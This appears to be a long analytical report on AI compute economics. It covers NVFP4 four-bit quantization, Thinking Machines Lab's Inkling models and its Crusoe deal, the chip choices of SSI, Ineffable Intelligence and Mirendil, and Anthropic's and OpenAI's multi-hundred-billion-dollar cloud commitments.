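A model's parameters do not naturally fall on these values, so the format divides them into blocks of 16 and gives each block a scale factor. Dividing the block by its scale factor turns its largest number into 6 or −6. Suppose a block contains 0.03, −0.11, 0.24 and its largest number, 0.60. The scale factor is 0.1. Dividing by it gives 0.3, −1.1, 2.4 and 6, which round to the available values 0.5, −1, 2 and 6. Multiplying these by 0.1 gives 0.05, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, which are close to the originals.

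The method works badly when one number is much larger than the rest. If the largest number in the example were 6 instead of 0.6, the scale factor would be 1 and the other three would round to zero. Small blocks limit how many other numbers one outlier can affect.

Each scale factor takes eight bits, which adds half a bit per parameter. For Inkling, the total is

975 billion × 4.5 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 548 gigabytes,

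compared with 1,950 gigabytes at 16 bits. NVIDIA gives the size of the actual files as about 592 gigabytes, probably because some parts of the model remain at higher precision.

Older Nvidia chips such as the H200 get only part of the four-bit format's benefit. According to the model card, they store the parameters in four bits but calculate with 16-bit inputs, which saves memory but doesn't use faster four-bit arithmetic. *NVFP4 Trains with Precision of 16-Bit and Speed and Efficiency of 4-Bit* (2025) describes Blackwell as the first Nvidia design to support four-bit arithmetic directly. The format therefore gives Inkling's users a reason to choose recent Nvidia GPUs.

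Training a model in four bits is harder than running a finished one that way, because rounding errors in one step affect the next. *FP4 at Scale* reports that Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in four bits and matched the accuracy of eight-bit training. Nvidia kept the most sensitive layers at higher precision and smoothed out outliers before rounding. It also rounded the calculated adjustments up or down at random, so that 2.4 becomes 2 in 60% of cases and 3 in the other 40%, which keeps the average correct.

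### Inkling 2 Small

Thinking Machines Lab used four-bit training for its next generation of models. It introduced the first of these on 5 November 2026. The model has 594 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for any one token, according to the lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

The first stage of pre-training covered 8.4 trillion tokens and took 68 hours on GB300 NVL72 racks, 凤凰网 reported from the lab's account. By the rule of thumb used earlier, this required

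6 × 17 billion × 8.4 trillion ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ operations,

about a thirteenth of the figure for Inkling. To finish in 68 hours, the cluster had to perform about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. That would take some 3,500 GPUs at the 16-bit speed assumed for Inkling. Four-bit arithmetic is faster, so the lab may have needed only one or two thousand.

The lab then ran RL on 2,048 GPUs for nine days. The run had 1,075 steps, averaging about 12 minutes each, and produced more than 17 million attempts at tasks such as writing code and using software tools. Google advertised "near-instantaneous" transfers of new weights. If the lab had paused for a few seconds at each step to copy them, the pauses would have added less than 1% to the run.

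Uneven task lengths were probably a bigger problem. Half of the attempts took eight minutes or less, but the slowest 1% took at least four hours, long enough for about 20 steps. Waiting for the slowest attempts at every step would have left most of the GPUs idle, so the lab probably let long attempts continue while it updated the weights.

Inkling 2 Small is much better than its predecessor, Inkling-Small, but needs more compute to run. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave it 31 points on the firm's general index, up from 13 for Inkling-Small. That would make it the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once the lab released the weights. The best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46 points. Inkling 2 Small also wrote about four times as many tokens per task as Inkling-Small and has 17 billion active parameters instead of 12 billion,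 so generating the tokens for each task takes roughly 4 × 17/12 ≈ 5.7 times as much arithmetic.

The lab kept the weights closed while outside testers finished their safety checks. By 24 November, people were running the model on home computers. The fastest result in RigBase's *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Small* came from an Apple M3 Ultra, which generated 31.6 tokens a second with a converted four-bit version.

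The lab trained most of the weights of an even smaller model, Inkling 2 Mini, in NVFP4, yet its researchers ran it on a MacBook Pro during a flight, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). Unsloth's *Inkling 2 Mini* gives instructions for Apple, Nvidia and AMD devices. Nvidia's format therefore does not tie a finished model to Nvidia's chips. The lab depends on Nvidia mainly for training and for serving many customers at once.

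### The Crusoe contract

The lab has turned to Crusoe for some of that serving. It signed a $65 million annual agreement with the neocloud in September 2026. According to ServerNews, Crusoe will run models on dedicated Nvidia HGX B200 systems, which are servers with eight first-generation Blackwell GPUs. The lab supplies the models and sets the requirements, while Crusoe operates the machines and the serving software and guarantees a level of service.

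The models include the Inkling family, two versions of the Chinese open-weight model GLM, and versions the lab has fine-tuned. The companies are also considering using the service to generate synthetic training data (text that a model writes) in bulk.

NVFP4 also lets one server run Inkling, which would otherwise need two. Eight B200 GPUs have about 1.4 terabytes of memory in total, too little for the 16-bit version of the model but more than twice what the four-bit NVFP4 version needs.

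At the illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, $65 million would rent about 2,500 GPUs for a year. The real number is probably lower, since the fee also covers Crusoe's work. Even if the Google contract were worth only $2 billion over six years, its annual revenue would be about five times that $65 million. The lab is a major customer for Crusoe. The deal took contracted annual revenue from Crusoe's managed inference business above $100 million, and the lab could account for nearly two-thirds of that.

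The contract is good evidence that the lab buys from several cloud providers, and that it will pay one to run its models when it doesn't want to run them itself. It does not reduce the lab's reliance on Nvidia, because Google and Crusoe both use Nvidia GPUs for the lab. Using the same hardware probably made Crusoe easier to add, since the lab could use models and software it had already prepared for Nvidia hardware.

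## The chips chosen by three other young labs

Fortune (2026) counts Thinking Machines Lab among the "neolabs", companies founded in the past two years to build frontier AI, many of them by people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Three other young labs have announced chip deals that can be compared with its contract. Google or Nvidia chose to publicise each deal, so the three aren't a random sample and exclude any lab that rents its chips quietly.

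### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, an AI researcher, and Daniel Gross, who had run AI at Apple. Gross was the first chief executive but left for Meta a year later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Sutskever now has the job.

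SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 from Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global and others, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia, Alphabet Reportedly Back Ex-OpenAI Exec Ilya Sutskever’s AI Startup*. It raised about $2 billion more in 2025, in a round led by the investment firm Greenoaks that valued it at $32 billion.

SSI plans a single product, a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. It has no revenue, and by July 2026 it had released no notable model or research paper. Sutskever has described the research only as concerning "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be near. SSI's choice of chips is hard to judge because TPUs work best on large, regular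 matrix multiplications, and outsiders don't know how much of SSI's work consists of these.

Google announced at its Cloud Next conference in April 2025 that SSI would use TPUs for its research and development (Data Center Dynamics, 2025). The same week, two sources told Reuters that SSI was mainly using TPUs rather than GPUs, an unusual choice when Nvidia had more than 80% of the market for AI chips. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* treated the deal as part of Google's effort to sell more of its chips to outside customers, after first keeping them for itself. Darren Mowry, who ran Google's partnerships with startups, said of companies like SSI that "the gravity is increasing dramatically over to us".

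Google said TPUs would speed up SSI's research, but that reason would apply to any fast chip. Investment may have influenced the choice. According to one Reuters source, Alphabet had invested in SSI, but so had Nvidia. Reuters could not find out the terms, and all three companies declined to comment. If the source was right, Nvidia was a shareholder in SSI in 2025 while SSI did most of its work on Google's chips.

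SSI's next deal was a long-term partnership with Nvidia, announced on 27 July 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). It gives SSI access to Vera Rubin systems and increases its compute "by an order of magnitude". Nvidia also made a "substantial investment" in SSI after seeing some of SSI's closely guarded research. The two companies will also work together on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms, so SSI may have some influence on the design of later chips.

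Neither company disclosed the size of the investment or the number of chips, as Hemmadi (2026), in *Nvidia backs Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence with chips and money*, pointed out. Seetharaman, a Reuters reporter, put the investment at $5 billion in equity, citing a person briefed on the deal, and Bloomberg had reported the same amount earlier. If Nvidia bought new shares at the old valuation of $32 billion, it received

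$5 billion ÷ ($32 billion + $5 billion) ≈ 13.5%

of the company, in addition to anything it already owned. A higher valuation would mean a smaller stake.

SSI wrote on X that Nvidia's investment "will let us 10x our compute in the next 12 months". Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, also quotes the company's explanation that its research had become "worth scaling". It isn't clear what SSI is counting. A Vera Rubin GPU does several times as much arithmetic as the TPUs that Google was renting out in April 2025, so SSI could reach ten times the computing power with far fewer than ten times the chips.

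The $5 billion would cover much of this. At the illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour used earlier, it would rent about 48,000 GPUs for four years, or about 24,000 if Vera Rubin costs twice as much. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) mentioned the SSI deal in a story about circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then spends money on the supplier's products. In SSI's case the money would probably take an extra step, with SSI paying whoever owns the machines and the owner paying Nvidia for them.

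SSI's published reasons explain why it wanted more compute, but not why it went to Nvidia instead of ordering more TPUs. Sutskever called the deal a "big bet on the Vera Rubin platform" without comparing the platform with any other. The deal came together within weeks, according to two people who spoke to Seetharaman. That left little time to test the lab's own software on both kinds of chip at scale, although SSI could have run such tests before the talks began. SSI credited Nvidia's investment with making the expansion possible, so the offer of money probably mattered a lot.

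It is not known whether SSI has kept its TPUs. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that SSI had until then relied mainly on TPUs, and its headline described the deal as "shifting SSI away from Google chips". But SSI has not announced that it is giving up its TPUs, and its joint announcement with Nvidia does not mention them. Even if SSI keeps them all, they could become a small share of its compute. For example, if SSI started with one unit of compute, all of it TPUs, and grew to ten units in a year by adding only Nvidia chips, Nvidia would supply nine of the ten.

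SSI and Nvidia also have not named a cloud provider or a site for the new systems. Google could host them, since six weeks earlier it had agreed to provide Vera Rubin machines to another young lab. SSI could therefore move most of its work to Nvidia's chips and remain a Google Cloud customer, but it could just as easily rent from one of Google's competitors.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver founded in London, had already ordered Vera Rubin machines from Google. Silver spent more than a decade at DeepMind, Google's AI research company, and led the work on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). AlphaGo beat the world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi given only the rules.

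Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in its seed round, the largest in European history according to Google Cloud (2026). Ashurst, the law firm that advised Google on the investment, gives Ineffable's valuation as $5.1 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the investors received about 22% of the company. The investors included Google and Nvidia, along with the venture capital firms Sequoia, Lightspeed and Index Ventures.

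Silver wants to build what the company calls a "superlearner", a system that acquires knowledge and skills from its own experience without relying on human data. Most labs, including Thinking Machines Lab, start with human data and use RL afterwards. Ineffable wants to use RL alone, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. AlphaZero began by playing random moves against itself, and after each batch of games DeepMind's software adjusted the network to favour the moves that had led to wins. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, but Ineffable hopes its system will rediscover language and science, where it is much harder to write a program that scores every attempt. The company does not have a product yet.

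Learning this way takes a lot of compute because the lab has to generate its own training data. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training on a token costs about six operations per active parameter. Generating a token costs about two, because it needs only the forward pass. A lab that trains on existing text pays for the six and gets the text itself almost free. Suppose an RL lab can learn from only one in four of its model's attempts. For each useful token it then needs

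4 × 2 + 6 = 14 operations per active parameter,

more than twice as many. The difference in time is probably larger still, because generation also keeps chips waiting for memory. An RL lab may also need many ordinary processors to run the games or simulations in which the model acts.

Google announced its agreement with Ineffable on 16 June 2026, at a company event in London. Google is the lab's "preferred cloud partner", so Ineffable is probably free to rent from other providers too. Ineffable will have "one of the largest clusters" of A5X, Google's successor to the A4X Max machines that Thinking Machines Lab uses. A5X is built on Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, which also join 72 GPUs. Google did not publish the number of racks, the price, the length of the contract or when the cluster would start work. According to Dina, Vera Rubin reached full production only in July, after Ineffable's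 agreement was announced.

Silver said the lab had "evaluated the space" and Google was "the best fit for our reinforcement learning infrastructure". Google Cloud added that learning from experience needs fast networks and a close connection between training and generation. Google raised the same problem of moving weights in its announcement about Thinking Machines Lab, but it should matter more to a lab that does only RL.

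These are reasons for Ineffable to choose Google over another cloud provider, but they don't explain why it chose Nvidia's GPUs over Google's TPUs. Google contrasted its "AI Hypercomputer" with simple GPU rental, but that is its brand name for its combination of chips, networks, storage and software, which TPU customers also get. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, praised the Jupiter network and the storage, neither of which depends on Nvidia.

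Google even had a TPU intended for this kind of work, a design for RL and serving that it presented in April, but it may not have been able to deliver enough of those chips in time for Ineffable. Unfamiliarity with TPUs is a less likely explanation, at least for Silver, since DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs just to generate the games for training AlphaZero. But a new company can't take DeepMind's internal software with it, and the engineers it hires may have more experience with GPUs. Neither company has published the results of Ineffable's evaluation or confirmed that it included TPUs.

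Ownership doesn't settle the question either, because Google and Nvidia both owned part of the lab, and the published accounts don't give the size of either stake. Google would have gained from a TPU order as both the chip's designer and the cloud provider.

### Mirendil

Mirendil chose both Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs. Its founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, met at Google about seven years ago, according to Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm that invested in the lab. Both later worked at Anthropic. Neyshabur co-invented SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation), a training method that looks for parameter values where small changes barely increase the model's error, which tends to make the model more reliable on data it has not seen.

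Mirendil is much smaller than the other two labs. Enterprise DNA (2026) reported that it raised $200 million in seed funding at a $1 billion valuation in the summer of 2026. Mirendil wants to automate AI research. Researchers currently design an experiment, run it, study the results and decide what to try next. Neyshabur argues that their speed has limited progress in AI, and Mirendil is building systems to take over more of that cycle. This could require many small experiments on unusual designs as well as a few large training runs.

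Google announced the contract on 6 August 2026, less than two months after Mirendil's seed round, without giving a price. Enterprise DNA, citing a TechCrunch exclusive, put the contract's value at more than $100 million over several years. At the illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, $100 million would pay for about 1,300 GPUs for three years. That is a small cluster by the standards of Thinking Machines Lab's multibillion-dollar contract, but the sum is at least half of Mirendil's seed funding.

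Mowry (2026), in *Mirendil taps AI Hypercomputer TPUs and GPUs for pre- and post-training applications*, says Mirendil uses a mixture of chips because this let it get compute "very quickly" and lets it keep matching each workload to the chip that suits it best. Mowry was writing as a Google vice-president, so both reasons come from the seller. Neyshabur's own statement mentions only "scale and flexibility", which is consistent with either reason.

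Mirendil's hardware is good evidence for the first reason. When Google announced the deal, Mirendil was already using a cluster of TPU v5p chips, while the Nvidia systems were "coming online soon". Google introduced the v5p in December 2023 and had since released two newer generations and announced a third. A v5p does at most about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so it takes five or six of them to match one current Nvidia GPU. A lab that could have any chip immediately would probably not start with the v5p unless the price was very low, so Mirendil seems to have taken what Google had available.

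Being willing to use either chip helps in a shortage. Suppose a lab needs the equivalent of 1,000 GPUs and the provider has only 400 free. If the lab can also use TPUs, and the provider has enough of them, it can make up the difference at once, while a lab whose software runs only on GPUs has to wait or go to another provider. Tarre (2026), in *Mirendil taps Google Cloud AI hypercomputer for research*, notes that demand for AI computing exceeded supply in parts of the market and that access to Nvidia's hardware was a particular concern for developers.

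The second reason is plausible but harder to check. A lab might pre-train a fairly standard model on TPUs, whose large pods suit long, regular jobs, and use GPUs for RL or for experiments that need custom code. Mowry does not say which jobs Mirendil runs on which chips, or how the money is divided between them. The Nvidia systems had not yet started work, so the lab could not have had much experience of using both kinds of chip on this cluster.

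Using both chips also has drawbacks. The lab needs two versions of any hand-tuned kernel and has to check that both give nearly the same results. It can't easily combine TPUs and GPUs in a single training step, because they use different networks for their fastest connections, so in practice it would run each job on only one type of chip. If it trained a model on TPUs and generated answers on GPUs, it would have to convert the weights and send them over a slower network after every RL update.

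Google has taken on some of this work. According to Mowry, its engineers helped design the combined system, and Mirendil manages both kinds of chip through the same Google service for training clusters. The founders' experience probably helps too, since they have worked at Google and at Anthropic, which uses TPUs alongside Amazon's Trainium chips, and so would have known what it takes to run a lab on more than one kind of hardware.

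Google's announcement does not mention an investment in Mirendil by Google or Nvidia, though either company may have invested. The table below names only Kleiner Perkins as an investor in Mirendil. SSI has two rows because its main supplier changed.

| Lab | Date of announcement | Chips | Cloud | Investors | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | April 2025 | Google TPUs | Google Cloud | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, Greenoaks; reportedly Alphabet and Nvidia | Faster research |
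| SSI | July 2026 | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Not disclosed | As above, with a new Nvidia investment reported at $5 billion | Research ready for ten times the compute |
| Ineffable Intelligence | June 2026 | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Google Cloud | Google, Nvidia, Sequoia, Lightspeed, Index Ventures | Best fit for RL |
| Mirendil | August 2026 | Google TPUs (v5p first) and Nvidia systems | Google Cloud | Kleiner Perkins | Quick access; matching work to chips |

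## The largest cloud commitments: Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google's cloud by July 2033, more than twelve times the highest reported value of Thinking Machines Lab's April contract. A cloud provider that signs a young lab hopes it will grow as Anthropic has. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and as late as November 2025 its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it took in $17 billion.

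OpenAI has signed contracts of similar size, but Anthropic's are much better documented. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. The prospectus and its later amendments give minimum payments, dates and exit terms that AI labs normally keep secret.

### How Anthropic came to rely on TPUs

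In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million TPUs, in an expansion worth tens of billions of dollars. It expected more than a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026.

Six months later, Anthropic ordered much more TPU capacity in an agreement with Google and Broadcom, which turns Google's TPU designs into chips a factory can make. Anthropic (2026) called this its "most significant compute commitment to date". Tom's Hardware reported that the agreement covers about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity from 2027. At roughly $50 billion a gigawatt, that would cost about $175 billion to build.

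Anthropic pays for TPUs through several contracts. Its equipment leases through Broadcom total $161.2 billion, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). The chip leases last about five years, so they will cost around $32 billion a year once all the equipment is working.

The contract with Google Cloud is separate. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) describes it as a hosting deal that Anthropic signed in March 2026 and the companies amended several times up to October. It runs from April 2026 to July 2033 and includes a true-up, which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. The minimum was $114.5 billion in the October filing and rose to $121.3 billion a week later, when Anthropic first amended the filing. If Anthropic spent only $100 billion by the end of the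 contract, it would owe Google another $21.3 billion, subject to some exceptions.

Anthropic has also agreed to take more TPU capacity from Google and other providers between 2028 and 2031. It expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion, but the contracts don't fix the amount. The bill will depend on how much capacity the providers deliver, how they deploy it and what it costs by then (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

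With the later figure for Google Cloud, these three items come to

$161.2 billion + $121.3 billion + ($125 billion to $150 billion) ≈ $408 billion to $433 billion.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic's TPU-related commitments at roughly $400 billion, about the same as the total from the October figures. Both totals include the whole Google Cloud contract, although some of that money may pay for services other than TPUs. Earlier press reports put Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud at $200 billion over five years. Zinner could not establish whether that figure covered the same agreements.

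The prospectus doesn't show whether TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's GPUs. Anthropic attached the Broadcom and Google contracts as exhibits but blacked out the price of each pod of chips (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). A lab choosing between the two chips therefore can't use the largest known TPU order to compare their prices.

### Who pays for the TPUs first

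Epoch AI traced roughly $35 billion of debt used to buy TPU systems for Anthropic to lease, enough for more than a gigawatt of capacity. Lenders lent much of this money in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Broadcom reassured them by agreeing to support much of the financing, under certain conditions, if Anthropic stopped paying.

Broadcom also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, but only for the rent on the chips. Anthropic never receives the money. When a quarterly payment falls due, it can give Broadcom a note, which is a promise to pay later, in place of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. After five years, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to

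$1 billion × (1 + 0.09/4)²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion.

This credit is expensive for a company with more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, so Anthropic may never use much of it. It is probably most useful as a backup in a bad year.

In March 2026, the month of the hosting deal, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more before the end of 2030. Anthropic can ask for the additional money only if it meets revenue targets and certain conditions in its compute contracts with other companies. By the end of June, it had drawn none of this money. Google may also buy shares in Anthropic's public offering, which would reduce the remaining $20 billion by up to $10 billion.

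### Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX

Amazon was already a large investor in Anthropic before Google's latest purchase, having put in about $8 billion in instalments from 2023, according to Fortune (2026). In April 2026 it invested another $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud, between May 2026 and April 2036. This contract also has a true-up, and its main chip is Amazon's own Trainium. inter.capital, an investment website, puts the planned capacity at up to five gigawatts.

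By October Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Zinner lists another $15 billion still to come, so Amazon had probably paid the first $5 billion of the promised $20 billion. It releases the rest in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones.

Under a joint agreement made in November 2025, Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, Azure (*Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026). Anthropic has since raised its minimum commitment to $44.9 billion, payable from November 2026 to June 2033, mainly for Nvidia systems. It can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. That right could matter because Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU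 capacity it rents from others was running late.

The company's biggest Nvidia supplier is neither Microsoft nor Google. Between May and October 2026 Anthropic signed a series of contracts with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, for up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia capacity into 2029. It expected all the machines to be available in December 2026, at a price of about $3.1 billion a month. That is

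12 × $3.1 billion ≈ $37 billion a year,

slightly more than its average annual minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined, which Sean puts at about $34 billion. So the largest outside customer for TPUs also spends enormous sums on Nvidia GPUs, at least while it waits for the Broadcom equipment. SpaceX had the machines and could hand them over within months.

Getting compute quickly costs more, however. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion that quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which the company said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. The SpaceXAI contracts probably account for much of this spending. Anthropic plans to replace such capacity with cheaper long-term capacity through Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners find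 the land and power, run the data centres and lease them to Anthropic.

None of these agreements can be exclusive, since they overlap in time. The table gives the terms after the November amendment.

| Supplier | Signed | Value | Period | Main chips | Supplier's financing | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | March 2026, since amended | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | TPU | About $10 billion in March 2026; up to $20 billion more | If Google commits a serious breach |
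| Broadcom | 2026 | $161.2 billion | About five years per lease | TPU | Up to $42 billion of credit for rent | If either side defaults |
| Google and others | 2026 | Estimated at $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | TPU | As above for Google | Amount not fixed |
| Amazon | April 2026 | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Trainium | $18 billion so far; up to $15 billion more | If Amazon commits a serious breach |
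| Microsoft | November 2025, since enlarged | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Nvidia | Up to $5 billion | As with Amazon, or for undelivered capacity |
| SpaceXAI | May to October 2026 | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Nvidia | None disclosed | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

### How much Anthropic has really promised

In the autumn of 2026, the press published at least four totals for Anthropic's commitments, from $518 billion to $895 billion. The totals differ mostly because they include different things, though Anthropic also signed new contracts during that period.

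The lowest comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a copy of the Reuters story, lists six partners: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and AMD. In that order, their figures add up as follows:

111.1 + 110 + 31.4 + 161.2 + 84.5 + 20 ≈ $518 billion.

Anthropic described about 80% of this as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The first four items total $414 billion, which matches that share. The xAI contracts were largely cancellable, and the AMD figure was an expected value.

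When Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October, it left the total blank, so journalists added up the contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) added $417 billion of agreements to the $125 billion to $150 billion estimate for later TPUs. Three days later, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) put the TPU and GPU contracts at $800 billion.

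On 2 November, Anthropic disclosed purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). This is the best figure to use because it is the company's own and covers contracts that the earlier lists missed, including some Anthropic signed after September. It also includes leases on equipment and buildings that are not yet ready.

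But the total leaves out the later TPU capacity, because the contracts for it have no fixed price. Anthropic expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under all its contracts without a fixed price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The TPU estimate probably makes up most of that.

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion belongs to agreements that one side can already end or that still have conditions to meet. A supplier may first have to raise money, find a site or get regulatory approval, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Subtracting this leaves

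$895.4 billion − $213.8 billion = $681.6 billion,

or 76% of the total.

Some of this remainder may not be firm either. Of the $69.8 billion due in the year after September 2026, only $4.3 billion falls under the agreements with exit rights or open conditions. Two months of the SpaceXAI contracts will cost more than that, so Anthropic has probably not counted them among those agreements, perhaps because neither side can give notice before 2027. If Anthropic gave notice at the first opportunity, it would owe SpaceXAI at most about $22 billion for December to June, a small part of the advertised $120.5 billion.

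The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much firmer. They total $276.2 billion, which Anthropic owes even if demand for Claude falls. The Broadcom leases are similarly hard to escape and bring the total to about $437 billion. Anthropic could avoid paying this only if a supplier failed to meet its obligations or the two sides renegotiated.

Half of the $895.4 billion is due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Other companies are building most of what it will use, relying on its promise to pay. To help pay for these commitments, Anthropic planned in mid-November to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment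 No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

Outsiders can check only part of this against the partners' own filings. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the prospectus with the 2026 securities filings of Anthropic's partners and found 18 relationships. Both parties named each other in only four, which were with Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and the data-centre company Nscale. Alphabet's filings did not name Anthropic, Google's largest known AI customer, so the figures for that relationship come from Anthropic.

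### OpenAI's contracts

The headline values of OpenAI's largest cloud contracts total nearly $700 billion. These figures come from announcements and press reports, which, unlike Anthropic's prospectus, don't give exit terms. They also date from when the companies made or enlarged the deals. Anthropic's minimum with Google rose by $10 billion between September and November 2026, so OpenAI's figures may well have changed too.

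Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. For the next nine months it had a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it any new order before going to a competitor. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI since 2019, gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised as a more conventional company. Under the same agreement, Microsoft ended up with about 27% of OpenAI, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services over an undisclosed period.

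Oracle agreed in July 2025 to develop 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for OpenAI under Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building data centres. The Wall Street Journal later valued the contract at about $300 billion over roughly five years, starting in 2027. The first Stargate sites use Nvidia GPUs. The contract is the largest of the deals in which the cloud provider announced no investment in its customer.

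In November 2025 OpenAI committed $38 billion over seven years for Nvidia systems on Amazon Web Services. In February 2026 the companies added $100 billion over eight years to the agreement, and OpenAI agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. At the same time, Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at the start and $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions.

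OpenAI also added Google Cloud as a supplier in 2025. Like Thinking Machines Lab, it uses Nvidia systems there, and it runs ChatGPT on them. The contract's value and length are not public.

| Supplier | Date | Value | Length | Main chips | Supplier's investment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion | Not disclosed | Mainly Nvidia | About 27% of OpenAI | Announced contract, not exclusive |
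| Oracle | July 2025 | Reportedly about $300 billion | About five years from 2027 | Nvidia | None announced | Announced contract, reported price |
| Amazon | November 2025, enlarged in February 2026 | $38 billion, then $100 billion more | Seven years, then eight | Nvidia, then Trainium | Up to $50 billion | Announced contract, not exclusive |
| Google Cloud | 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nvidia | None announced | In use, not exclusive |
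| Google | Reported in October 2026 | Not known | Not known | TPU | Not known | Plan |

Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in August 2026 that OpenAI's existing and planned Nvidia systems would total about 12 gigawatts by 2030, and could reach 16, according to 财联社's *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (2026). At $50 billion a gigawatt, 12 gigawatts would cost $600 billion to build. Adding this to the cloud contracts would count some of the same money twice, because many of these GPUs will sit in data centres that Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon run for OpenAI, and those companies can use OpenAI's payments to buy the chips.

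### The report that OpenAI will buy TPUs

On 27 October 2026 The Information reported in *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips* that OpenAI planned to buy Google's chips. It cited one unnamed person and could not find out the price or other terms. Reuters repeated the report in *OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips, The Information reports* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google's Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) described the plan as part of an effort to add computing power quickly. 财联社 reported that OpenAI and Google declined to comment.

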